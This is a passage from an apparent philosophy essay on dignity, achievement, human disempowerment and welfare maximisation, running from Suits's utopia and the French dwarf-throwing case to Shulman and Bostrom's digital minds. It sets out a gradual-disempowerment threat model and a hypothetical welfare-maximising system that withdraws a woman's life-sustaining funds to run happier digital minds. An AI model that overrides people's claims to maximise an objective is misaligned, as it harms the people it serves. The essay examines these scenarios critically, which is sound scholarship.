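The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed games as the main occupation of utopia in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts the rule that she must use a club because the rule makes golf possible. A robot that never misses does not spoil her game, just as a car does not spoil a marathon. But Suits ended with a doubt about whether games would be enough. His Grasshopper imagines that the people of utopia discover they have only been playing games and conclude that their lives are worthless. They insist that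 houses built by hand are better and that old scientific problems need solving again, and finally they outlaw the machines.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives Gay a better reason to continue. For Bradford, an achievement is a difficult process that competently produces some result, and much of its value comes from the effort and skill that the difficulty demands. A concerto is just as difficult for Gay even when a humanoid can play it perfectly, so mastering it would still be an achievement. She would lose the chance to be great by comparison with every other player, and she might also lose an audience.

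Experience with board games suggests that both reactions are real. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and millions of people still play. In the board game Go, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he could not defeat. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of moves by professional Go players and found that the players made better and more original decisions after such programs appeared. These cases are encouraging, but Go players still compete with other people for human titles, and a world in which nobody needs any human skill would take away much more.

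Useful work is the hardest thing to replace. Nadia could keep playing the violin for the challenge, but if a machine would treat her patients better, practising medicine for the same reason would put her sense of purpose ahead of their health. If she cares about them, she should let the machine operate, and it could not honestly tell her that it needed her. Her life would then have to depend more on the people who want her in particular. Her daughter wants her rather than the world's best mother, and an old friend wants to talk to someone who shared their past.

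### Whole societies

The machines need not seize power to leave people without it. The humanoids take over Two Rivers largely through decisions that make sense to the people who make them. Aurora accepts a free dinner, the salesman stops working because he can, and the bank protects its money. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe how something similar could happen across a society in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without a central brain or a plan:

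1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human labour, organisations that refuse to use it lose to those that do.
3. Institutions then depend less on people, so strikes, votes and refusals to cooperate have less effect.
4. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.
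5. Eventually people may be unable to recover their influence, even if the institutions around them stop meeting their basic needs.

A welfarist might ask why this would be bad if the machines kept looking after everyone. Mill faced the same question about a perfectly good king in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He answered that such a king would rule "a mentally passive people", who would lose the ability to think about their common affairs because nothing depended on their conclusions. His objection applies even if the king never makes a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues add a more practical worry, that people with no influence cannot correct the system if it stops looking after them.

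Critics reply that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them about the danger and help them prevent it. People could keep their shares and votes, and each could have an expert adviser. Retired people already produce little and are still a powerful group of voters. But pensioners live in countries that need younger citizens to work and fight, so their position is weaker evidence about a country that needs no one to do either. Good advice may also not be enough. An adviser can correctly tell the head of a firm that keeping human staff will bankrupt her unless her rivals keep theirs too, but she then needs an agreement with those rivals or a law that binds them all.

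Countries with large oil revenues are a better comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Many have remained autocratic, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one. The comparison is imperfect, since even an oil state needs people to run it. But if it holds for AI too, people would do best to secure a say in how they are governed while their institutions still need them.

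## Dignity against consent: the dwarf-throwing ban

The humanoids kept people safe by overriding their choices. Governments sometimes override a competent adult's choice in order to protect his dignity, even when he is in little danger. The best-known case involves Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who earned his living by letting customers in discotheques throw him. He began working for a company called Fun Production in July 1991. He wore protective gear and landed on an air bed a short distance away. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, told the judges who later decided the case that the shows had come to France from the English-speaking world, particularly Australia. On 25 October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned that day's show at the Embassy Club. Wackenheim wanted the work, so he and the company went to court.

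### The rulings

French law gave mayors the power to protect public order, which traditionally meant peace, safety and public health. The administrative court in Versailles annulled the ban in February 1992 because nobody had shown that the event would disturb the town. The court said the mayor needed a particular local reason to stop the show, even if it was degrading. Wackenheim's agents said he would be back at work within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France's 'Flying Dwarf' Wins Court's Support*. Later that year a court in Marseille annulled a similar ban in Aix-en-Provence and went further by holding that the show did not offend human dignity.

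France's highest administrative court reversed both decisions on 27 October 1995. The Conseil d'État's *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995) held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may ban a degrading show even without any local trouble. The judges objected to "using as a missile a physically handicapped person who is presented as such". They said the show undermined dignity "by its very object", regardless of the safety measures or Wackenheim's willingness to take part for pay. The commentary *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* points out that the ruling allowed mayors to ban such shows but did not oblige them to. The town of Morsang-sur-Orge (2025), in its programme for public talks on dignity, describes the ruling as the first to make dignity part of public order.

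Fun Production gave up the shows and Wackenheim lost his job. He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said there was no work for people with dwarfism in France, and that the job did not offend his dignity because "dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer asked, "Are the courts to rule on citizens' happiness?" France replied that the ban protected Wackenheim's right to respect as a human being. It added that it would be shocking to abandon that principle for one man's material interests, to the detriment of the community he belonged to.

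In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee rejected most of Wackenheim's complaints without considering their substance. It considered only whether the ban discriminated against him, so it never decided whether he had a right to earn his living by being thrown. It found no discrimination. The ban applied only to people with dwarfism, but the Committee thought that only they could be thrown. It also accepted that the ban was necessary for public order, which "brings into play considerations of human dignity". It acknowledged that similar reasons might justify banning other activities that France allowed, but did not think this made the ban discriminatory. Neither the Committee nor the Conseil d'État explained what dignity is.

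### Price and dignity

Most modern accounts of dignity start from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price, such as a chair or skill at work, can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant attributed dignity to humanity, by which he meant the rational nature that allows people to set their own ends and act on moral principles. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* explains that, on his view, a person cannot lose any of this dignity.

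In his formula of humanity, Kant tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, always as an end and never *merely* as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the journey for reasons of his own. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot agree to what is really going on. By this test the customers did Wackenheim no wrong, since he knew what they would do and wanted the money.

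But the formula also applies to how people treat themselves. Kant thought that people wrong the humanity in themselves if they sell a tooth or undergo castration for a career as a singer, and he might well have said the same about hiring oneself out to be thrown. This would still not give the mayor a reason to step in, because Kant treated such duties as a matter of ethics rather than law. He held that the state may use force to protect people's freedom from one another, but not to make them respect themselves.

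### Rank, worth and respectful treatment

In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out that dignity once belonged to people of high rank, such as nobles and bishops. He argues that modern law has extended this high standing to everyone. Courts must hear a person's side of the story, for example, and may not impose degrading punishments.

Royal courts in Europe kept people with dwarfism as entertainers, but nobody treated dukes that way. A show that revives the custom seems to put Wackenheim back in a lower rank. Yet people of high rank also expect to run their own affairs, and few dukes would have let a mayor forbid them a pastime because it was undignified. High rank also brought restrictions. A French nobleman, for example, could lose his privileges by taking up a trade. Waldron's account therefore leaves open whether the rank that everyone now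 shares includes a duty to live up to it.

Another view, on which Keown based the inviolability of life, is that dignity is an inherent worth that all human beings share. On this view, Wackenheim's consent might not settle the matter, because he did not acquire his worth by choosing it and so perhaps cannot sign it away. But being thrown does not reduce a worth that nobody can lose, so the court still needed to show that throwing him failed to respect it. With the phrase "by its very object", the Conseil d'État asserted that it did, without saying why. The Marseille judges had considered the same kind of show and disagreed.

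Michael Rosen's *Dignity* (2012) separates both of these ideas from a third, that respecting someone's dignity means treating them respectfully. Humiliating or degrading someone violates dignity in this sense, so what an act expresses matters as well as the harm it does. This best explains what was wrong with the show, in which a crowd enjoyed treating a man as an object. But the meaning of an act depends on its setting. A human cannonball at a circus is also used as a projectile, and the audience admires her. The Independent called Wackenheim a stuntman, which is probably closer to how he saw himself. The judges' words "presented as such" suggest that his case was different because the organisers were selling his disability and not his skill. That may be right, but it depends on how the performance went and how the audience took it, which the ruling hardly discusses.

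The ban may also have been disrespectful. *A human right to assisted dying?* describes the physician Jonathan Mann's list of dignity violations, which includes reducing people to members of a group and singling them out. The show did both to Wackenheim, and the ban arguably did too, because it barred him from a job over how people with dwarfism would appear.

### A limit on choice or a ground of it

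The legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguish dignity as empowerment from dignity as constraint in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), which explains why both sides could appeal to dignity. On the empowerment view, people have dignity because they can direct their own lives, and it gives them rights, including the right to make choices that others find degrading. On the constraint view, dignity limits what people may do, even to themselves and even if everyone involved agrees. Wackenheim relied on empowerment and the Conseil d'État on constraint. A law "protecting dignity" can therefore widen or narrow a person's freedom, depending on which view it follows. Beyleveld and Brownsword favour empowerment.

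The best defence of the ban is that the shows may have harmed people who had not consented to them. Customers who learn in a discotheque to see a person with dwarfism as something to throw may mistreat other people of short stature in the street. Little People of America, an association of people with dwarfism, supported a ban in Florida in 1989 partly for this reason. Mill could accept this argument, because it appeals to harm to others. But it requires evidence that the shows made people behave worse. The Conseil d'État did not need such evidence, because it condemned the show itself rather than its effects.

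Defenders of the ban can also question how free Wackenheim's choice was. He said he had no other work, and people with few options often accept terms they would otherwise refuse. His lack of options matters, but it is a weak argument for the ban, which removed his best option without giving him another. As with the widows of Singur, the best response to doubts about his choice was to improve his alternatives. If the mayor had found him a decent job, it would then have been possible to learn whether he still wanted to be thrown.

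### Macklin's objection and the replies

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003) that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or "vague restatements of other, more precise, notions". She thought anything useful in them amounts to respect for persons or for their autonomy. The French ruling illustrates her concern. The judges overrode Wackenheim's autonomy, so they must have meant something else by dignity, but they did not say what. If they had needed to name a harm, such as injury or stigma, his lawyer could have challenged the evidence for it.

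In *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct*, Baertschi (2014) replies that respecting a person's worth cannot be the same as respecting their autonomy. If it were, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate dignity, which he thinks only some libertarians would accept. Macklin's supporters can answer that slavery and severe poverty also take away most of a person's autonomy. The philosopher Linda Barclay's reply, summarised by BioEdge (2026), is harder to answer. She argues that hospital staff violate patients' dignity by treating them as social inferiors, for example by being rude or careless with their privacy. A doctor could respect a homeless man's autonomy by explaining every option and following his decision exactly, yet still treat him with open contempt.

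People who have no autonomy are an even clearer case. Tony Bland could make no choices after Hillsborough, but it would have been wrong for his nurses to leave him naked in a corridor or joke about his body. Macklin can say that this fails to respect him as a person, but then "respect for persons" has to cover everything that others call dignity, and it is no more precise. In his review of the debate, *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, Hofmann (2020) similarly notes that writers also use "autonomy" vaguely and as a slogan. Macklin is right that a court should not ban something merely by invoking dignity, but courts can keep the word if judges are required to explain which kind of disrespect they mean.

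### Religious and secular foundations

Religious accounts give dignity a foundation that does not depend on what a person can do. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced a papal letter on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. *Rerum Novarum* held that nobody has the right to agree to treatment that defeats the purpose of his being, and that a worker who accepts starvation wages out of necessity still suffers an injustice.

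Catholic teaching grounds dignity in the belief that God created human beings in his image. In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), the Vatican's doctrinal office distinguished the dignity people have simply by existing, which nothing can remove, from the social dignity they lack when they have to live in degrading conditions. This distinction helps with the puzzle about inherent worth, because a show can degrade a man's circumstances without making him worth less. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on artificial intelligence, warned against valuing people by the work they can perform and held that their worth does not depend on skills, intellectual achievements or success. On this view, Gay is worth just as much after the humanoids surpass her at the violin, but someone who does not believe in God needs another reason to think so.

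Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, gives a secular account of dignity. She begins with three severely brain-damaged infants, Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup. English courts allowed doctors to withdraw their life support so that they could die with dignity, although the infants could not reason and were probably not conscious. Ryan takes the term "recognition respect" from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who used it for a disposition to give a fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. On her account, treating patients with dignity means taking seriously every morally relevant fact about them, such as their vulnerability and the people who love them, and acting accordingly. She looks to settled practice to find out who deserves such respect and which facts matter, so she does not need to identify a special property that all human beings share.

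Her account protects infants, whom Kant's appeal to reason seems to leave out. Respecting Wackenheim in this way would also have meant considering what the French courts neglected: his need for work, his own view of the show and its effect on other people with dwarfism. But the account gives no weights to these considerations, so two careful officials could reach opposite decisions. It also relies heavily on current practice, and for centuries accepted practice allowed people to treat those with dwarfism as curiosities. Ryan sees the flexibility as a strength, though it gives little protection to someone whose society overlooks the relevant facts.

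### Honouring dignity and promoting it

Suppose that bullies at a school humiliate ten pupils every term. The head teacher, Claire, learns that she could shock the bullies into stopping by forcing one innocent boy, Hugo, to stand on a stage while the whole school mocked him. If she wants to maximise respect for dignity, she compares ten violations with one and puts Hugo on the stage. Giving dignity more weight does not help him, because even if Claire ranked it above every other good, one violation would still be fewer than ten.

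The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes *promoting* a value, which means bringing about as much of it as possible, from *honouring* it, which means respecting it in one's own actions even if that leaves less of it overall. To honour dignity, Claire rules out every option in which she humiliates a pupil, then looks for the best of the rest. She might supervise the corridors and punish the bullies. If that prevents six of the ten humiliations, she must accept the other four, even though using Hugo would have left only one.

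Claire could try to get the same result by counting only the violations she commits herself. This would protect Hugo from being used to stop the bullies. But if she expected to lose her temper and humiliate two other pupils next week unless she humiliated Hugo today, she would have to humiliate him to minimise her own violations, which honouring dignity also forbids.

The four pupils who are still suffering may ask why Hugo's dignity counts for more than theirs. Claire can answer that it does not, and that she may not use any of them to protect the others either. The philosopher Frances Kamm developed this answer. If morality allowed Claire to sacrifice Hugo, it would allow her to sacrifice anyone whenever doing so protected more people, and all the pupils would lose their status as people whom others may not use in this way. Shelly Kagan replied that they would gain a different status, as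 people whose protection justifies greater sacrifices. Kamm's argument explains why Claire cannot give her pupils more of the first status by violating it, though it does not prove that this status is the more important one. If fewer humiliations elsewhere could make up for Hugo's, his dignity would have an equivalent, which in Kant's terms means it would have a price. Claire owes respect to Hugo himself, who is more than a container for respect or welfare.

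Honouring dignity also raises problems. If humiliating Hugo would save a city, most people would probably want Claire to do it, and those who agree must say how many lives have to be at stake before it is permissible. Claire also needs a rule for how much risk of humiliating someone is acceptable, since almost anything she says in front of a class might do so. A maximiser avoids both problems by comparing everything on a single measure.

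France's reply to Wackenheim set one man's interests against respect for the community he belonged to. If his dignity included the right to choose his own work, the mayor treated him much as Claire would have treated Hugo, overriding one person's dignity to increase respect for others. If dignity instead limits what people may do even with their own bodies, the mayor overrode only a preference. The Conseil d'État assumed that dignity is such a limit, without arguing for it.

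## Replacing people with happier minds

Claire, the head teacher, could only choose among her existing pupils. A welfare maximiser with advanced technology could also create new beings, and some might be far better than humans at turning money and energy into wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such a being a super-beneficiary. They have in mind computer programs with feelings and desires. They assume that AI of the right design could be conscious, and ask what would follow.

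### Nine routes to superhuman wellbeing

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could get more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.

1. They could multiply quickly. Copying a program takes moments, so only the supply of hardware would limit their numbers.
2. They could be cheap to support, since they need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
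3. They could think fast. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
4. They could be happy more of the time. Human pleasures evolved to motivate our ancestors, and they fade with boredom and habit. Designers could remove those limits.
5. They could feel more intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal does it as much good, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers could create pleasures to match the pains.
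6. They could have desires that are easy to fulfil, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist.
7. They could have stronger desires than humans. This is harder to make sense of, because a person's choices show how much she wants one thing compared with another, but not how her desires compare with someone else's.
8. They could have more of the goods on an objective list. A digital mind might keep up a larger number of deep friendships, pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation, and never do anything wrong.
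9. They could be a more efficient size. If wellbeing grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, a vast number of tiny minds would produce the most. If it grows faster, a few giant ones would. It would be a coincidence if minds of human size were the best value.

Hedonists will care most about digital minds' extra pleasure, and desire theorists about their easily satisfied or strong desires, but low costs and fast thinking matter on almost any theory. Aiming for flourishing does not protect humans from replacement either. On Aristotle's account, flourishing means fully exercising one's characteristic capacities, and Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could do this at least as well as a human does. They are less sure what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

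An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that the list mixes large populations with individual super-beneficiaries. Fast copying would produce many minds whose combined interests outweigh ours, but it would not make any one of them a super-beneficiary. The difference matters because most people already accept that a rescuer with one boat should save the larger group, but find it much harder to accept that everyone should give way to a single individual.

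### The utility monster

Nozick introduced both the experience machine and the "utility monster" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Utility monsters, described in the extract *Constraints and Animals*, gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. If each of us would lose 100 units of wellbeing by dying and a monster would gain 101 from each person it ate, utilitarianism seems to require us all to be eaten. Nozick thought this was unacceptable.

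Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell develops this doubt in *Negative Utility Monsters*. He thinks it would be irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, which suggests that a hundred good years are not worth twice as much as fifty. If there is a limit to how well one life can go, Nozick's monster cannot exist, and people who think they are imagining it are imagining a creature that is already content and gains little from each meal.

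Suffering has no such ceiling, so Chappell imagines a monster in endless agony instead. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would give this monster a year of relief. Chappell thinks we should give it any resources that nobody yet owns, and concludes that one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's. He suggests that Nozick's case seems worse because that monster starts out comfortable, and many people think benefits matter more when they go to the badly off.

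This is a good defence of helping the worst off, but it gives little support to creating super-beneficiaries, because a mind that does not exist is not suffering. The ceiling does not protect humans either, because a maximiser can create billions of moderately happy minds whose total happiness will still exceed ours.

### One budget, two uses

Suppose Nadia, the doctor, is now forty-eight and has twenty years left at the hill clinic. A computer system manages her savings, which pay the £60,000 a year she needs to live, including her heart treatment. Her life contains 9 units of wellbeing a year. For the same money, the system could run 1,000 digital minds at £60 each. Each mind would enjoy 10 units for every year it experiences and think five times as fast as Nadia, so it would gain 50 units per calendar year. Together, the minds would gain 50,000 units a year. Nadia's daughter and patients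 would lose something too, but too little to affect the comparison.

| View | If the minds do not exist yet | If the minds already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Create the minds and let Nadia die | Fund the minds and let Nadia die |
| Only existing beings count | Support Nadia | Fund the minds and let Nadia die |
| Rights view | Leave Nadia her savings | Leave Nadia her savings |

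Under total utilitarianism, everyone should act as a welfare maximiser would. Its defenders can argue that the minds' happiness is as real as Nadia's, and that it is prejudice to prefer one human life to a thousand better ones. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, if super-beneficiaries existed and humans were no longer useful to them, we ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish.

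The view that only existing beings count follows the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". It protects Nadia as long as nobody creates the minds. Once the minds exist, their interests count too, and 50,000 is still more than 9. A strict version also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Few philosophers accept that, and many prefer to give existing people some extra weight.

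Under a rights view, the system may not take Nadia's savings, however many others would benefit. She has less protection if the money comes from public funds and the minds already exist with the same rights as hers. An equal share for each of the 1,001 claimants would be £59.94. That is almost enough for the minds, which could perhaps get by if they thought a little more slowly, but Nadia would die. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about a universal basic income, and say that governments could avoid this result only by favouring humans, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both.

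Shulman and Bostrom are wary of favouring humans, because people once used similar arguments to defend racial supremacy. Owing more to members of our own community, as governments assume when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners, may not justify favouring humans either. A digital mind that works as an adviser or personal assistant may belong to that community more than a stranger abroad does. Limits on reproduction seem easier to defend. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would restrict that too.

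### The case for sharing

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise between giving everything to humans and giving everything to super-beneficiaries. In their example, super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. A total utilitarian should think this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might think it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times what humanity has now.

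The first figure is simple arithmetic, but the second depends on how much people gain from extra wealth once they are rich. Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth makes the future better for humans by the same amount. If humans take 0.01% instead of everything, they give up four such increases, so they would keep 90% of the possible gain only if there were forty in all. The 90% estimate is much more plausible if extra wealth eventually does little for people. It also depends on the growth happening, since 0.01% of Nadia's budget is only £6.

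The compromise is most attractive before anyone knows which side will win. If each side otherwise has an even chance of taking everything, a total utilitarian and someone who cares only about humans can each expect only about half of what they want. Both do much better by agreeing to share. Shulman and Bostrom add that sharing guards against moral error, since nobody can be certain which view is right.

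But a maximiser that agreed to share only to avoid a contest would have no reason to keep sharing once it had won, because the last 0.01% could support a great many more happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that making the arrangement last is the harder problem, and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who are happy and want to preserve the arrangement. It may be wrong to design someone's desires so that she will agree to your terms, and they note that many people would object to parents who engineered a child this way. They reply that a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers must choose desires for a digital mind. They add that a well-designed mind need not have suppressed wishes that conflict with the ones it was given. Even so, a mind's consent is poor evidence that the terms are fair if its designers built that consent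 in.

### Persons as containers

The political philosopher John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) why maximising total wellbeing seems the wrong aim. A sensible person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, such as an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if one sympathetic spectator felt everyone's desires and balanced them like his own. But the person who suffers at the dentist's also benefits, whereas Nadia gets nothing in return if she dies to make room for the digital minds. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

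Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, makes the same complaint by comparing people, as utilitarians see them, to cups of sweet or bitter liquid in which only the liquid has value. To show where this view leads, he imagines killing his rich, bad-tempered Aunt Bea, who wants to go on living, and giving much of her money to a children's hospital. If nobody found out and enough children benefited, the killing would produce the best balance of satisfaction, and a utilitarian would have to call it a duty. Regan argues instead that each of us has inherent value, which does not depend on how happy or useful we are and is equal in all who have it. He extends this value to animals and uses it to argue for abolishing commercial animal farming.

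The Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer accepted that the total view has this implication. He wrote in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) that this view treats conscious creatures like "receptacles of something valuable". Breaking one is no loss, provided that someone can first pour what it holds into another without spilling any. He warned against taking the image too literally, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist outside a conscious being. Singer was discussing the claim that eating meat is good for farm animals because farmers would otherwise not breed them. *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two versions of this claim. In the first, a short, happy life is better for the animal itself than no life. In the second, the animal's death may harm it, but a new animal makes up for the loss from the point of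 view of the world.

Singer once suggested applying the total view only to beings that are not self-aware and, for self-aware beings, counting only those that already exist. This suggestion, which he later dropped, would have protected Nadia from replacement by minds not yet created, but not from replacement by minds already running.

Nozick had a good reply to the claim that a short life benefits whoever gets it. He imagined a couple who have an extra child in order to kill it at the age of three. The child would not otherwise have existed, and three happy years are better than none, but once the child exists it has claims against its parents. Digital minds could have similar claims against their creators. Shulman and Bostrom expect that there will be commercial pressure to delete a mind as soon as a newer version can earn more on the same hardware, so there could be huge numbers of very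 short lives. The argument for replacing Nadia with happier minds would also justify replacing those minds with still happier ones.

### Valuing each person separately

In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell admits that some forms of utilitarianism treat people as containers, but argues that the best form does not. One utilitarian might want to relieve Bob's agony only because doing so will reduce the amount of pain in the world. Another can hold that pain is bad *because* it is bad for the person who feels it, and help Bob for his sake. If the second became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob, she would no longer see relieving it as worthwhile in itself, but the first still would.

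This does not fully answer the charge, because someone can help people for their own sakes and still see them as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poisoned people. Saving either would produce the same total, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks her indifference is a serious moral mistake. Connie values only the total and sees each person's welfare as a contribution to it.

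He recommends a view he calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, on which each person's welfare is a separate thing worth wanting for its own sake. If Connie held this view, she would feel torn. She would still save someone who had more to gain, but she would regret the other person's death as a loss that the benefit to the survivor did not cancel.

The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that Chappell has identified two different views. *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) reports Lazar's argument that total wellbeing just *is* the wellbeing of all the individuals taken together, so nobody could value the whole for itself and the parts only as means. *Value Receptacles* gives a plausible example of someone doing that. Chappell does not care whether he gets a massage on his left foot or his right, because he wants that kind of pleasure and either foot will supply it. Connie mistakenly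 treats two people as interchangeable in the same way.

Chappell's reply describes well how a decent utilitarian would think, but it does not save Nadia. A token-pluralist system would value her life for her own sake, and the lives of the existing minds for theirs. It would find the choice painful and still cut off her money, because 50,000 units outweigh 9. A commenter on Chappell's *equal vs identical value* (2009) drew the same distinction, saying that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles.

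Chappell also suggests that death does further harm by cutting short a person's plans and projects. Suppose this adds a loss of 50 units to Nadia's death. Over her remaining twenty years she would have 20 × 9 = 180 units of wellbeing, and a slightly happier human replacement would have 20 × 10 = 200. The gain of 20 is smaller than the extra loss of 50, so the system would leave her alone. But the digital minds would gain a million units over the same period, so the extra loss would not stop the system from replacing her with them.

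He has more trouble with minds that do not exist yet. Nobody can want a possible person to be happy for that person's own sake, since there is no such person. Chappell suggests that we might want it "for the sake of the world, perhaps". This leaves a difference between Nadia, who would lose her life, and a possible mind, which would lose nothing if nobody created it. A utilitarian could give priority to existing people because of this difference. Chappell leaves this open, saying only that respect for the separateness of persons does not require it.

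### Why a person's good matters

Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) offers a different way to explain why replacement seems wrong. Darwall argued that the idea of a person's good depends on the idea of caring for that person. On his account, to call something good for Nadia is to say that anyone who cares about her should want it for her sake. A friend who sits with Nadia in hospital wants her to be happy out of care for her, not out of a general wish for more happiness. Someone who saw no reason to care about Nadia would, on this account, see no reason to promote her welfare.

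Velleman, in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that a person's good matters only because the person does, much as a means matters only because of the end it serves. Trading the person for the benefits would therefore be a mistake, like selling a car to buy petrol for it. He concludes that people have no right to end their lives solely to gain benefits or avoid harms, though he allows that someone might do so to preserve their dignity. *Is Human Dignity the Ground of Human Rights* sums up his idea as "Your interests matter because you matter".

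A utilitarian can answer that caring about a person *is* wanting her life to go well, so the person has no separate value that could count against her welfare. *Senior Literature Review Fall 2018* (2018), a set of notes from a Pomona College philosophy seminar, makes a related point about the step Velleman takes from Darwall. Anyone who wants something green wants something coloured, but need not have a separate desire for colour. Likewise, wanting something for Nadia's sake may involve caring about her, but this doesn't show that she has a value independent of her good.

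This is a serious objection to Velleman's view of suicide. If a dying patient is in pain and wants to end her life, it is hard to see how keeping her alive against her interests respects her. The objection is much weaker as a defence of replacement. Even if caring about Nadia is only wanting her life to go well, that gives no one a reason to want her life replaced by a better one.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard treats persons as the source of value. When Nadia decides to open a clinic, she thinks the clinic is worth the effort because it matters to her. She assumes that *she* matters, and Korsgaard thinks consistency requires her to assume the same of others. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard extends this to animals and argues that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. She therefore doubts that we can simply add up what is good for different creatures, because the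 total may not be good for anyone. Harvard Medical School's *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* also bases the moral standing of animals on Kant's ethics, and concludes that it is wrong to perform painful, invasive or fatal experiments on them.

If Korsgaard is right, the 50,000 units in the example are a thousand separate goods of 50 units, each of which matters to the mind that has it, rather than one large good that outweighs Nadia's life. But if we can't add up goods across minds, it becomes harder to explain why the rescuer with one boat should save the larger group. Darwall and Velleman also don't say what to do if the thousand minds already exist and need the same money as Nadia, since each would then matter in the same way as she does. Their accounts are most useful before the minds exist, when there is nobody for whose sake the system could create them.

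### A system told to maximise welfare

A designer who tells a system to maximise welfare probably wants it to look after people. But the instruction refers only to the amount of welfare, so the system has a reason to keep Nadia alive only while the resources she uses couldn't produce more welfare elsewhere. Making the system value each person separately, as Chappell recommends, would not change what it does.

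Changing the sum brings other problems. A system that maximised *average* wellbeing could succeed by killing everyone less happy than average. Nozick pointed out that this rule would let one person kill everybody else if it made him ecstatic enough. A system that counted only existing beings would protect Nadia until someone created the digital minds, and would then favour them over her. Anyone could gain control of its resources by creating enough happy minds. Giving the system a fixed list of people to count would prevent this, but it would then ignore children born later and any digital minds that really could suffer.

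A limit on what the system may do would protect Nadia better than a new formula. For example, the system could be allowed to promote welfare by any means except taking what an existing person needs to live in order to support someone who would benefit more. If digital minds count as persons, the same limit would stop companies from deleting them to make room for newer versions. It would also make creating a mind a serious commitment, since nobody could later withdraw its support to put the money to better use. Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule that would suit this limit, requiring anyone who wants to create a new being to first set aside enough money to meet its needs.

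## Chatbots trained on users' approval

No company trains a chatbot to maximise wellbeing, because nobody can measure wellbeing accurately enough. Chatbot companies have relied instead on whether people like the answers, which is much easier to measure. This is often a good proxy for benefit, since a user whose program still doesn't run will say so. It is a worse guide when a user asks whether to leave her husband, because she may like the answer now but not be glad of it a year later.

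### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The company then trains it to give useful replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the usual method, which works roughly like this:

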